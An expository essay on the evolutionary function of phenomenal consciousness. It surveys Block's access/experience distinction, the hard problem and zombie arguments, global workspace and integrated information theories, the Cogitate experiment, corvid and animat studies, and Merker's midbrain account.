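# Why Phenomenal Consciousness Evolved: What Experience Adds to Unconscious Sensory Processing

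## What the question asks

Phenomenal consciousness, or experience, is the felt side of a mental state, such as the dryness of a dry mouth, the redness of a berry or the hurt in a burn. Philosophers often follow Thomas Nagel in saying that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Humans have experience, and many researchers think that other animals do too, though they disagree about which ones. Conscious creatures evolved, so a biologist can ask why natural selection produced or kept experience, just as one can ask about wings or kidneys. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, complain that philosophers and neuroscientists have mostly avoided this question. It is hard to answer because animals seem able to do so much without experience.

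Suppose a thirsty antelope comes to a waterhole in the dry season. As it lowers its head to drink, the grass on the far bank moves.

A chain of sensors and reflexes could do a lot for this animal. Cells that respond to the saltiness of its blood could start it walking towards water, and cells in its eyes that respond to motion could make it freeze. If the two systems were connected, a strong enough alarm signal could stop it drinking, and a strong enough thirst signal could raise the threshold for alarm, so that a badly dehydrated animal would tolerate more movement in the grass than one that drank this morning. The chain could also learn, so that after one attack from the grass, a smaller movement would set off the alarm. None of this requires feeling. What would the animal gain if it also felt its thirst and saw the grass the way a person does?

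An animal's sensors already provide information about its surroundings, so providing that information doesn't explain what experience adds. A state with no felt quality could also make the animal drink or pull away from a thorn, so these reactions don't explain what the feelings of thirst and pain add. The Open University's online course *Introducing consciousness* makes the general point that whatever effects a felt state has, it seems an unfelt one could have them too.

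### Experience and access

Some of the trouble comes from the word "consciousness". In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) separates phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, a distinction that most later writers use. He admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, so he points to it with synonyms such as "experience" and examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. He defines access consciousness by what it does. A state is access conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Those conditions together are enough, but Block does not require speech, because he wants to leave room for access in animals such as chimpanzees. If the moving grass can only make the antelope freeze, the antelope has no access to it in this sense, but it comes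 much closer if it can also use what it detected to pick another bank or to stay away tomorrow.

The puzzle is about experience rather than access. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, 2015) observes that access contributes to an animal's cognitive functions by definition, so its usefulness is not puzzling. How hard it is to explain experience depends on whether experience and access can occur without each other.

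Block thinks that experience and access can occur separately, at least in principle. Suppose that you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On Block's reading, you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. He grants that the case rests on introspection. A sceptic could say that you processed the noise only unconsciously before noon, and that this left enough of a trace for you to misremember hearing it. Block has to invent an example of the opposite case, access without experience. He bases it on blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex guess correctly about things they deny seeing. He imagines a patient who needs no prompting to guess. The patient just knows that there is an X on the blind side, in the way that some people just know what time it is, but has no visual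 experience of it. Block does not know whether any such person exists.

Others doubt that experience and access are two different things. The philosopher Jennifer Church replied to Block that the concept of a phenomenal property may just be the concept of a property to which we have a special sort of access (1995). In *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (1996), Block allows that experience and access may turn out to be one thing in the brain, just as water and H2O are different concepts of one substance. In that case, whatever explains the evolution of access also explains the evolution of experience.

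The distinction matters here mainly because of a bad inference that Block found throughout the literature. People with blindsight do not use what they detect on their blind side to reason or plan, and several writers concluded that the function of experience must be to make information usable. But people with blindsight lack both access to the stimuli and experience of them, so the lack of access could explain the whole deficit. The inference attributes to experience a function that access obviously performs. Block says the conclusion may still be true, since the lack of experience may cause the lack of access. But it needs separate evidence, and many proposals about why experience evolved face the same objection.

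### The hard problem

The best-known statement of why experience is difficult to explain is the philosopher David Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Chalmers calls "easy" the problems of how a brain discriminates stimuli, integrates information, directs attention or reports its own states. They may take a century or two to solve, but we know that a solution would be a mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is why any of this processing comes with experience. Chalmers contrasts this with the case of genes. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, it would have been a mistake to ask what makes it a gene. But a complete wiring diagram of the antelope would explain how moving grass made it freeze and still leave open why the freezing came with dread.

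Why experience evolved is a different question from how the brain produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) separates how consciousness comes to exist from what function, if any, it has, and progress on one need not bring progress on the other. Darwin could explain the peacock's tail by the choices of peahens without knowing what a gene was. Similarly, someone might find out why selection kept experience without knowing how nerve cells produce it. Chalmers says that experience may have a function, but that naming the function will not be enough to explain the experience.

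### Function, adaptation and byproduct

"Function" is ambiguous too. It can mean what a trait now does in the working of the animal (its causal role), or the effect that explains why natural selection spread or kept the trait (its evolutionary function). Fitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with feathers. In most living birds, the wing feathers generate lift. But fossils show that the dinosaurs from which birds descend had feathers before they had powered flight, so powered flight cannot explain why feathers first spread, though it can explain why flight feathers later became lopsided. The ostrich's ancestors flew, but its wing feathers may now help with display or with keeping its temperature steady.

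A present use of experience is weak evidence about its origin. People use experience to judge wine, but no one thinks it evolved for that. Felt thirst may help an animal plan a route to water today even if it began as something else. Fitch and colleagues are willing to study either kind of function, but the question of why experience evolved is about its selected effect, the effect for which natural selection favored it.

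Experience might also be related to selection in several ways. It could be an adaptation with an advantage of its own, like the heart, which selection favoured because it moves blood. It could be an inseparable part of an adaptation, like the contraction of the heart muscle, which brings no advantage beyond pumping because contracting is how a heart pumps. Experience would be like this if feeling thirsty is what a certain way of managing the body's water consists in. Or it could be a byproduct, like the sound of the heartbeat, which comes with the pumping and does nothing for the animal. Robinson and colleagues give the example of the eye's blind spot, which exists only because the optic nerve has to leave through a hole in the retina. They also allow for accident, where a trait spreads by chance. Blackmore and Troscianko similarly distinguish the possibility that consciousness has a function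 of its own from the possibility that it inevitably accompanies other evolved capacities.

An inseparable part and a byproduct are easy to confuse, since neither has an advantage of its own. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen without the trait. Blood would still flow if the heart made no thump, but the animal would die if its heart stopped contracting.

### Zombies and natural selection

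A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature that matches a human being in every physical respect and has no experience. It says "ouch" and feels nothing. Hardly anyone believes that zombies exist. Their use is in an argument against materialism, the view that the world, minds included, is wholly physical. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, sets it out in numbered steps. Let P stand for all the microphysical truths about the universe and Q for the truth that someone has experience. Then:

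1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.
4. Therefore materialism is false.

Step 3 causes little dispute. If a world could match ours physically but contain no experience, then the physical facts do not settle all the facts. The dispute is mainly about steps 1 and 2. Something is "conceivable" in this argument if no reasoning, however good, could rule it out without looking at the world. A flying pig is almost certainly conceivable in this sense, but "2 + 2 = 5" is not.

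The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected step 1, arguing that people who think they have imagined a zombie have not imagined it in enough detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* covers another objection. If zombies are conceivable, then so is experience that has no effects, and it is hard to see how anyone could know or talk about something that never affected them. Chalmers answers that we are directly acquainted with our experiences and need no causal link to know them. Critics of step 2 point out that we can conceive that water is not H2O, even though it could not have been anything else. Chalmers replies that we are really imagining a world whose lakes hold some other liquid that looks like water, and that such a world is possible. He thinks that materialists cannot explain zombies away like this, because something can look like water without being water, whereas anything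 that feels like experience is experience. After decades of debate, neither side has done much to persuade the other.

In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, Flanagan and Polger (1995) defend conscious inessentialism, the view that any intelligent activity we carry out with experience could in principle go on without it. They ask why, in that case, evolution added experience. Imagine a real antelope and a zombie antelope, which behaves identically but has no experience. Both freeze at the same twitch of the grass and leave the same number of calves. Selection works through differences in survival and reproduction, and there are none here. If experience never changes what an animal does, selection cannot have favoured it for its own sake.

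How much this proves depends on the kind of duplicate. A creature made of different parts might behave just like an antelope and feel nothing, but that would not show that feeling has no effect in antelopes. Block compares this to a computer that runs on water. An electrical machine could carry out the same computations without water, but the water in the first machine would still play a causal role. Polger (2000), in *Zombies explained*, likewise argues that the possibility of unconscious functional duplicates does not make consciousness causally inert. Robinson and colleagues make the same point with DNA, which carries heredity on Earth even if some other molecule might do so elsewhere. Selection can only act on variants that arise, and an unfeeling antelope with equally good behaviour may never have arisen. A drawback of this argument, as Robinson and colleagues note, is that it makes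 experience one solution among several, so evolution might not have produced it.

An exact physical copy that lacks experience poses a more serious problem. If it would do everything the original does, the physical parts are enough to produce the behaviour and experience contributes nothing to it. Chalmers has suggested that fundamental laws may tie experience to certain physical processes, so that it appears wherever selection favours those processes. This would explain why animals have experience, but it would not give experience any advantage of its own. A defender of zombies could say instead that experience does act on matter in our world, but would then have to deny that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.

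Anyone who looks for the function of experience is therefore already assuming that zombies are impossible. If some task requires experience, a creature without it will fail at that task, so no zombie could do everything we do. Fitch and colleagues concede that this can look like begging the question, since the thought experiment was supposed to show that experience is independent of behaviour. They reply that accepting the possibility of zombies means giving up too soon, because life also once seemed to need a divine spark, until biologists explained it as a set of processes. As they more or less say, this reply depends on what future science finds, and it doesn't prove that zombies are impossible. Looking for a function is still a reasonable way to work, provided that one treats it as a hypothesis that might fail.

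### "Then what happens?"

Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, argues that the hard problem is a distraction and that researchers should ask what happens after some content enters consciousness, including what its arrival causes, enables or modifies. He calls this the hard question and blames its neglect partly on method. Experimenters can control what reaches the eyes and ears, so they follow signals inwards from the senses and tend to stop where consciousness begins. He thinks that in humans almost anything can happen next, because we can respond to a thought in endless ways and then respond to the response. He suspects that simpler nervous systems have far fewer options.

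Dennett also denied that experience has the private, intrinsic qualities that many philosophers attribute to it, but his question is useful even to people who disagree. Suppose that the antelope consciously sees the grass move. Then what happens? To avoid the mistake that Block described, an answer has to name something that happens because the antelope saw the movement consciously, and that would have happened less well or not at all if it had processed the same information unconsciously. Fitch and colleagues point out that visual illusions do not show that vision is useless. Likewise, experience need not help every time, as long as it did better than unconscious processing on average over the long run.

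Many writers agree that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible, but this claim is too vague to test. Six answers are more definite, and several of them could be true together. Experience may be a global workspace, which makes the sight of the moving grass available to memory, planning and movement at once. It may be a common framework in which the antelope can relate the water, the grass, its own body and the directions in which it could run. It may be a measure of value, which lets the antelope weigh the badness of thirst against the badness of danger. It may be a check on what is real, which marks the movement as something seen now rather than remembered or imagined. It may create a self to whom the thirst and the danger matter. Or it may do nothing, in which case the antelope's behaviour and its survival would have been the same without it.

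## A workspace that shares information across the brain

A brain contains many specialised processes that work side by side. In the antelope, one detects movement, another stores the places where lions have attacked, and others control the legs. Each can do its job quickly and without conscious experience, but it can use only the information that reaches it. If no pathway runs from the antelope's motion detectors to its memory for places, detecting movement in the grass today will not help the antelope choose a safer bank tomorrow.

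In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, an account of how brains get round this limit. A global workspace is a limited-capacity system that makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. On Baars's theory, an animal is conscious of whatever its workspace holds. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later worked out how nerve cells might form such a workspace, in a version they call global neuronal workspace theory.

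### Competition and broadcast

*The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021) describes the steps by which information enters the workspace. A stimulus first activates a perceptual process that specialises in it. This activity is unconscious and may simply fade. But it may also spread to a core of widely connected cells, which send the information over long-distance connections to most of the network and keep it active. Workspace theorists call the sudden spread "ignition" and the sending "broadcasting". Many contents could ignite at any moment, but the one that does blocks the others. For example, when the antelope sees the grass move, it briefly stops noticing its thirst.

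This competition makes conscious processing serial. The specialised processes can run at the same time because they use separate circuits, but they share one workspace, so a second content has to wait until the first has gone. Something similar happens in the attentional blink, where people who look for two targets in a rapid stream of images often miss the second if it comes within about half a second of the first. Conscious processing is also slow, because a signal needs time to spread and take hold. In Dehaene's version of the theory, ignition happens roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a stimulus appears. That is too slow for the reflexes that protect an animal from immediate danger, and a person who touches a hot stove starts to pull away before feeling any pain.

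In return, the animal gets flexibility. Suppose a brain has twenty specialised processes. Connecting each of them directly to all the others would take 380 one-way links, but connecting each to a shared workspace, with one link in and one link out, would take only forty. More importantly, the animal can combine information in ways that neither evolution nor its own past has prepared it for. The sight of the grass can remind a thirsty antelope of an attack, and that memory can change its route to the water, even if those three things have never come together before.

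According to Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Dehaene also thinks the workspace keeps information for as long as the animal needs it, so the antelope can stay wary after the grass has stopped moving. He thinks it also compresses information, turning the flicker of a hundred stems into "lion", and passes the result on to further stages of processing.

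Workspace theorists have a definite answer to Dennett's question "Then what happens?" When the antelope consciously sees the grass move, information about the movement becomes available to processes that otherwise could not use it. On this view, experience would be an inseparable part of an adaptation, because being conscious of the movement would be having that information in the workspace.

### Unlimited associative learning

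Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka think that consciousness evolved together with a powerful kind of learning. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) explain the idea by analogy with the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities, such as metabolism and reproduction, that together are enough for it. Unlimited heredity, the capacity to produce lineages that can vary without practical limit, seems to require the whole list. If it has evolved somewhere, life has too. Birch and colleagues call such a trait a transition marker and propose unlimited associative learning as the marker for consciousness.

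Associative learning links a stimulus or an action with something good or bad. It counts as unlimited if it has five features:

- The animal can learn about a compound of several features, such as a tawny patch that moves in a certain way and has a certain smell.
- The compound can be new to it, with no inborn or previously learned significance.
- The animal can build one association on another. Once it has linked the smell with lions, it can link a bird's alarm call with the smell.
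- It can learn across a gap in time, when the first stimulus has gone before the second arrives. Psychologists call this trace conditioning.
- It can quickly change the value of what it has learned, as when a lion moves in beside a good waterhole.

This kind of learning needs integration, memory and valence (how good or bad a state is for the animal in it) to work together. Without integration, the antelope could associate danger only with single features, and it would run from everything tawny. If it integrated the features but couldn't remember them, it couldn't connect them with an attack that came ten seconds later. If it remembered the whole pattern but the pattern had no valence, it would have no reason to run.

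Birch and colleagues give a longer list of eight capacities, which includes global broadcasting. An animal must also be able to pay selective attention, represent the world and its own body, act, and tell the effects of its own movements from changes in the world. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, say that their proposed architecture closely matches Dehaene's workspace. In their model, systems for sensing, memory, value and movement meet in a central association unit.

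The argument for the marker is that this kind of learning requires all eight capacities, and that researchers who otherwise disagree widely would accept the eight together as enough for experience in a living thing. But Birch and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists also require a higher-order representation, in which the animal represents its own mental states.

The date comes from asking which animals can learn in this way. Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates can, along with some arthropods, such as honey bees and fruit flies, as well as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. If nearly all vertebrates have the capacity, it probably goes back to the first vertebrates, which lived in the Cambrian period, beginning about 540 million years ago. They also see the necessary architecture in well-preserved fossil brains of Cambrian arthropods and vertebrates. They suspect that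 the capacity evolved separately in the vertebrates, the arthropods and the octopus group, and that associative learning helped drive the Cambrian explosion, in which animal forms diversified very quickly. Animals that could learn would have moved into new niches, and their predators and prey would have had to adapt. Birch and colleagues do not think experiments can test whether learning helped drive the explosion.

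The list of animals is the weak point in the dating. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have each shown several of the five features, but in separate experiments. When Birch and colleagues wrote, they knew of no experiment testing whether any animal could combine the features, for example by learning a chain of associations between compound stimuli across gaps in time.

The link with experience is easier to test, at least in humans. People can learn some simple associations without awareness, but Birch and colleagues predict that unlimited associative learning is impossible with stimuli that a person does not consciously perceive. If someone with blindsight could learn this way about shapes in their blind field, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

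Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, doubt that learning is such a good guide to consciousness. They agree with the Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel, who warned in 1902 that associative memory is not enough evidence of consciousness, and they think that basic associative learning is far from enough. They also describe how behaviour can mislead. After repeated shocks that they cannot escape, many animals stop trying to get away even when they could. Researchers have produced this apparent despair even in headless cockroaches. Chittka and colleagues still think that several lines of evidence together make insect experience more probable.

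The first doubt only slightly weakens their proposal, because Ginsburg and Jablonka also exclude basic associative learning. A more serious difficulty is that a marker of experience need not be an effect of experience. Perhaps broadcasting, memory and value produce the learning on their own, and experience merely accompanies them. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that these processes constitute experience, so the advantages of the learning are advantages of consciousness. They admit "some gap" between experience itself and a description of behaviour and brain activity, but they think biology cannot get any closer.

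### The Cogitate experiment

Workspace theory also makes predictions about the brain. The Cogitate Consortium tested some of them against those of a rival, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it influences itself as a whole. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this, roughly by comparing the information the whole system generates with what its parts would generate separately. Tononi and his colleagues expect to find the physical basis of consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex, while workspace theorists emphasise the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

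*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Supporters of both theories, including Dehaene and Tononi, agreed in advance on what would count as a failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each while watching for a few targets. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 participants, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 people with epilepsy.

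According to workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should carry information about what people consciously see. The results partly supported this. A computer could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy using electrode recordings from the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing and over 95% using recordings from the back of the brain. But the researchers found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object a person saw, and almost none about which way a face was pointing, apart from a weak magnetic signal that may have leaked from further back. The participants could plainly see which way the faces pointed. The prefrontal cortex may broadcast only categories, in which case much of what we experience never passes through it.

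The timing was a bigger problem. The contents of consciousness change both when a picture appears and when it vanishes, so the workspace should ignite both times. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this double response. Weak signals are unlikely to explain the result, because many of these electrodes responded strongly when the picture appeared, and the same method found the double response in ten electrodes outside the prefrontal cortex.

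Workspace theorists also expected a brief exchange between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces or objects. This exchange did not appear on the planned measure, though it did on a second, exploratory one. Integrated information theory did no better overall. Some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, as the theory's supporters had predicted, but the sustained synchrony they expected there did not appear.

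Ferrante and colleagues note that either side could keep its basic theory and revise its claim about where in the brain to look. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, says that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. The experiment leaves the function of experience open because it had no condition in which participants processed the pictures unconsciously. The results bear on where and when the brain represents what people see, but they don't show what participants could do only because they consciously saw the pictures.

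### Crows that report faint stimuli

Birds have no layered cerebral cortex like ours, so they are a good place to look for a workspace built differently. Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, trained two carrion crows to watch for a grey square that appeared in half the trials. The square was sometimes bright and sometimes so faint that the crows detected it only about half the time. After a delay of 2.5 seconds, a red or blue signal appeared. The crow had to respond only to red if there had been a square, and only to blue if there had not. During the delay, the crow might know whether it had seen a square, but it could not yet prepare its response.

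The researchers recorded from 488 nerve cells in a region that does much the same job as the primate prefrontal cortex, and 262 of them responded selectively during the task. One group fired soon after a square appeared, and fired more for brighter squares. A second group fired mainly during the delay, and its activity predicted what the crow would report. These cells were active even when the crow reported a square that was not there. The review *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* puts the first response at around 225 milliseconds and the second at about 380 to 1,000 milliseconds.

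This resembles the sequence that workspace theorists describe, in which local processing is followed by a later stage that matches the report. Nieder and colleagues call it an empirical marker of consciousness in birds. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived about 320 million years ago, so either the basis of consciousness is at least that old or it evolved more than once. Güntürkün adds that some invertebrates may have suitable networks too, in which case consciousness in its simplest form may just help an animal keep track of what is important at the moment.

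Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, thinks the crows showed only that they could make a perceptual decision, settling on "square" or "no square" when the evidence was poor. Any animal that chooses using noisy information does this, and some activity in its brain must differ between the two choices. Gutfreund argues that a crow that felt nothing could have produced the same data, and that no experiment on animals could settle the matter. Even if Gutfreund is wrong about this, the evidence is incomplete, because the recordings came from a single region and do not show that the information reached the rest of the brain, as it must if the workspace broadcast it.

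### Simulated agents in harder environments

Unlike those two experiments, *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) addressed what selection favours. The researchers let small networks evolve in a computer. Each agent had two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements in between, each either on or off. Blocks fell towards the agent while drifting sideways, as in a simple version of Tetris, and it had to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each generation had 100 agents, which each faced 128 blocks. Agents with better scores left more copies, with random mutations. The researchers ran this for 60,000 generations, 50 times for each of four tasks.

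The easiest task was to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Only the wider blocks could set off both sensors at once, so an agent could sometimes tell the two apart from a single moment's sensor readings. In the hardest task, agents had to catch blocks of three and six units and avoid blocks of four and five, which required combining sensor readings from several moments.

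Albantakis and colleagues then measured the networks' integration, Φ, which is zero if a network's elements do not feed back into one another. In the easiest task, 13 of the 50 runs ended with agents that made no mistakes, and seven of those had a Φ of zero. In the hardest task, no agent was perfect, but all eight runs that ended with a score above 90% produced integrated networks. The best network without integration scored 89.8%. Integration also increased in the easy task when the researchers disabled one of the sensors, because the agents had to rely more on memory.

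The explanation is that, with only four hidden elements, a network whose elements influence one another can perform more functions than one made of separate chains. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that an unintegrated network could in principle solve any of the tasks with enough elements and time. Real brains take energy to build and run, so the pressure to use few elements is realistic.

The inference from integration to experience is much less secure, because it depends on Tononi's theory being true. Someone who rejects that theory can accept all the results and conclude only that selection favours compact circuits. The simulation also supports a workspace only indirectly, since elements can influence one another without broadcasting anything to many specialised processes.

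### Does broadcasting explain feeling?

Chalmers objected in 1995 that Baars's workspace theory does not address the hard problem. Broadcasting accounts for access, so even if workspace theorists are right about how the antelope uses the movement in the grass, their theory may explain why access evolved without explaining why experience did.

Some reply that no further fact needs explaining. On this view, once we know why information takes over the antelope's attention, stays in its memory, changes its plans and is hard to ignore, we know what its experience is, and the case is like that of genes after all. Dennett defended a view of this kind, and the neuroscientist Lionel Naccache has argued that access can account for experience. Fitch and colleagues add that anyone who divides consciousness into a functional problem and a separate problem of feeling has already implied that feeling has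 no functional basis, which is the point in dispute.

If this reply is correct, workspace theory also answers the evolutionary question. But experiments on the workspace give little reason to prefer the reply to the objection. Researchers usually find out what people experience by asking them, and people can report only what they have access to. If Block is right about the drill, a person who has not yet noticed it will not report the noise, and an experimenter will classify it as unconscious. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that workspaces existed long before experience did. If so, broadcasting is not enough to produce experience.

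### Basic arousal

Newen and Montemayor instead object that workspace theory covers only the attentive consciousness of everyday life and misses a form that evolved earlier, which they call basic arousal. Basic arousal is a sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other basic feelings, and it doesn't require focused attention. In their ALARM theory, its function is to raise an alarm when the body is in danger. Bodies usually correct themselves gradually, for instance by sweating more as the temperature rises, but sudden extreme heat requires an immediate response that overrides everything else.

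They admit that unconscious processes can trigger such a response, as with the hot stove. In their view, the pain is useful afterwards because it keeps the hand away from the stove, makes the person rest it while it heals, and teaches the person, after a single burn, to avoid other things that hurt. This account is more specific than saying that pain protects the body, but it does not show that the lasting signal has to be felt.

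The second type, general alertness, lets an animal focus on one thing among many. Its function is to support more advanced learning and decisions. A person who attends to smoke during a conversation can learn that smoke comes from fire and work out where the fire is. Newen and Montemayor think workspace theory describes this type of consciousness.

The third, reflexive consciousness, is awareness of one's own mental states or those of others. An animal that has it can plan far ahead and consider what others want or what they think of it. Newen and Montemayor regard it as general alertness directed at minds, so they count three functions but only two levels of experience.

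Newen and Montemayor's case against workspace theory rests largely on evidence that basic arousal does not need the cortex. Children born without a cortex seem to show comfort and distress, and cats whose cortex had been removed could still find their way around and solve a simple visual task in a maze. A sceptic can say of these striking observations what Gutfreund says of the crows. Newen and Montemayor also cite an experiment in which researchers woke anaesthetised macaques by stimulating part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The monkeys reacted to pain and to what they saw, and they lost consciousness again when the stimulation stopped. But these monkeys had a working cortex, so the experiment does not show that the thalamus can produce experience without it.

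A workspace theorist could also accept basic arousal as an early kind of workspace. As Güntürkün points out, Baars's theory never explicitly required a cortex, and a pain that drives everything else from an animal's mind looks very much like content that has won the competition for the workspace. But broadcasting cannot be what makes the pain bad, since a workspace can also broadcast something neutral, such as the sight of a cloud.

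## One spatial framework for comparing possible actions

A workspace can send the sight of moving grass to the systems that control the antelope's legs, but those systems still have to turn it into a direction to run. Each sense registers places in its own coordinates. The eyes register where an image falls on the retina, the ears locate a sound relative to the head, and the skin registers where something touches the body. These coordinates shift relative to one another as the eyes turn in the head and the head turns on the neck. When the antelope turns only its eyes to the left, a rustle straight ahead of its nose comes from the right of the centre of its view.

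The antelope's own movement causes more trouble. When it turns its head, the image of the far bank sweeps across its retinas, much as it would if the bank had moved. A creeping lion also shifts part of the image, but far less. Unless the brain can separate the motion the antelope causes from motion in the world, the antelope will be worst at spotting a lion when it turns to look for one. Klein and Barron (2025) point out in *Phenomenal interface theory* that a bacterium following a chemical towards its source may hardly need this correction, but eyes that form images are useless without it.

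### Efference copies

Brains make part of this correction with an efference copy, a copy of a motor command that the brain uses to predict or interpret the results of its own action. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (Vallortigara, 2021) compares it to a carbon copy sent to the sensory systems. Suppose the command is to turn the head ten degrees to the right. The visual system can predict from the copy that everything in view will shift ten degrees to the left, and subtract that shift from what the eyes register. Nothing is left over for the trees and the bank. If one patch of grass has shifted by twelve degrees, two degrees are left over, so something in that patch has moved.

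Fruit flies cancel the visual effects of their own turns this way, so the mechanism doesn't need a large brain. But it works only for movements the animal commands. When a gust of wind pushes an insect sideways, there is no command to copy, so the insect has to detect the push in some other way.

Chittka and colleagues trace the idea of a link between this problem and consciousness to the psychologist Margaret Washburn. She argued in the early twentieth century that animals constantly probe their surroundings and have to distinguish the sensations they cause from other sensations. Animals would have needed to do this as soon as they began to move about. Still, subtracting self-caused sensations is simple arithmetic, and people do it without being aware of it. For example, they move their eyes several times a second, yet the room they see stays still.

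### Merker's stable world

In *The liabilities of mobility*, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker (2005) treats that unawareness as a clue to why consciousness evolved. We experience a stable world in which we can act, but not the corrections that make it stable or the thousands of muscle movements that carry out our plans. Merker concludes that consciousness evolved to help mobile animals with centralised brains make decisions. On this view, we are conscious of what we need in order to choose an action, and the brain does the rest unconsciously.

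*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) explains that an animal has to choose which need to serve, which target to go for and which movement to make. If it makes these choices separately, they might not fit together, because the best target depends partly on where the body is and how it is moving, and the best target and movement both depend on what the animal needs. Thirst may be the antelope's most urgent need, the nearest water may lie straight ahead, and the easiest movement from its present stance may be a turn to the right. If it considers all three at once, it may do better with a pool slightly further off to the right, which it can reach without turning its back on the grass.

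To choose among needs, targets and actions together, the brain has to represent them in a form that lets each affect the others. Merker proposes that it does this with a simulation in which a model of the body moves around inside a stable model of the world, and needs pull the modelled body towards some things and away from others. He thinks being conscious consists in having a simulation with this structure.

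Merker's best example is breathing. People breathe without noticing while their blood gases stay at normal levels, but they feel a desperate need for air when those levels become dangerous. Automatically adjusting the breathing rate no longer helps, because the person may have to pull something out of their throat or climb out of a pit full of carbon dioxide. Merker thinks breathing enters consciousness because it now depends on choosing targets and actions. The example fits his theory well, but it also fits the workspace theory, since an emergency is the kind of content that should win the competition for access to the workspace.

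The simulation has a point of view. In *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self*, Merker (2013) reports locating his own with a nineteenth-century method. He looked at several places in turn, lined up pins along each line of sight and found that the lines crossed inside his head, four or five centimetres behind the bridge of the nose. We seem to look out from that spot with nothing in the way, although it is surrounded by tissue. Merker infers that the head from which we seem to look is part of the brain's model. This point of view gives the animal a "here" without requiring it to represent itself as a self.

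### A framework below the cortex

Merker's most disputed claim is that the simulation doesn't need the cortex. He starts from the fact that all the nerve cells that drive muscles lie in the midbrain or further down. Humans have only about a hundred thousand of them, compared with some 20 billion nerve cells in the cortex, so whatever the cortex contributes to behaviour has to pass through a narrow stretch of the brainstem.

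The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, contains layered maps of what the animal sees, hears and feels on its skin. These maps line up with each other and with the movements that turn the eyes and head. The colliculus also receives signals about needs from the hypothalamus and the neighbouring periaqueductal grey, and signals about actions from the basal ganglia. Everything the animal has to consider together when choosing an action therefore converges in one small region. Even jawless fish have this part of the midbrain, so the arrangement is probably about as old as the vertebrates.

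Some of the evidence comes from 750 operations that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper reviewed in 1954, in which surgeons removed parts of the cortex to treat epilepsy. Under only a local anaesthetic, the patients stayed conscious and kept talking even while the surgeon took out large pieces. However, each patient kept a good deal of cortex. Rats can lose all of their cortex and still groom, swim, play and defend themselves, and females that lost it soon after birth can raise pups.

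In the 1960s James Sprague removed the visual areas from one side of the cortex in cats, and the cats then ignored everything on the opposite side of space. When he also damaged the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, they began to turn towards things on the ignored side again. The cats had stopped responding partly because the first operation left the two halves of the midbrain out of balance, and the second operation partly restored that balance. The cats did not recover the ability to tell patterns apart, and turning towards a moving object does not prove that a cat sees it consciously.

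### Children born without most of their cortex

Merker looked for evidence about experience in children with hydranencephaly. In this condition, a stroke or other event before birth destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills their place. The brainstem usually survives. Merker joined an internet group for the children's families and read more than 26,000 of its messages. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families on a trip to Disney World. Their affected children were between ten months and five years old.

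The children smiled and laughed, and they cried or arched their backs when something upset them. They responded differently to familiar people and preferred particular toys and tunes. Some learned to kick hanging trinkets to make a noise, or to use a switch to turn on a favourite toy, and they showed pleasure when it worked. Some had absence seizures, brief lapses in which a person becomes unresponsive, and their parents could tell when these began and ended. Merker argues that a child must be conscious to have a lapse of consciousness. In an earlier medical report, Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four such children and judged all of them conscious.

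Most of these children have some cortex left, which might explain what they can do. Merker replies that the remnants are often damaged or disconnected. He also points out that the children usually hear better than they see, although the surviving cortex often includes visual areas and rarely includes auditory ones. Their good hearing is strong evidence that the brainstem can guide their responses to sound. We can infer less from their poor vision, because the condition often damages the optic nerve.

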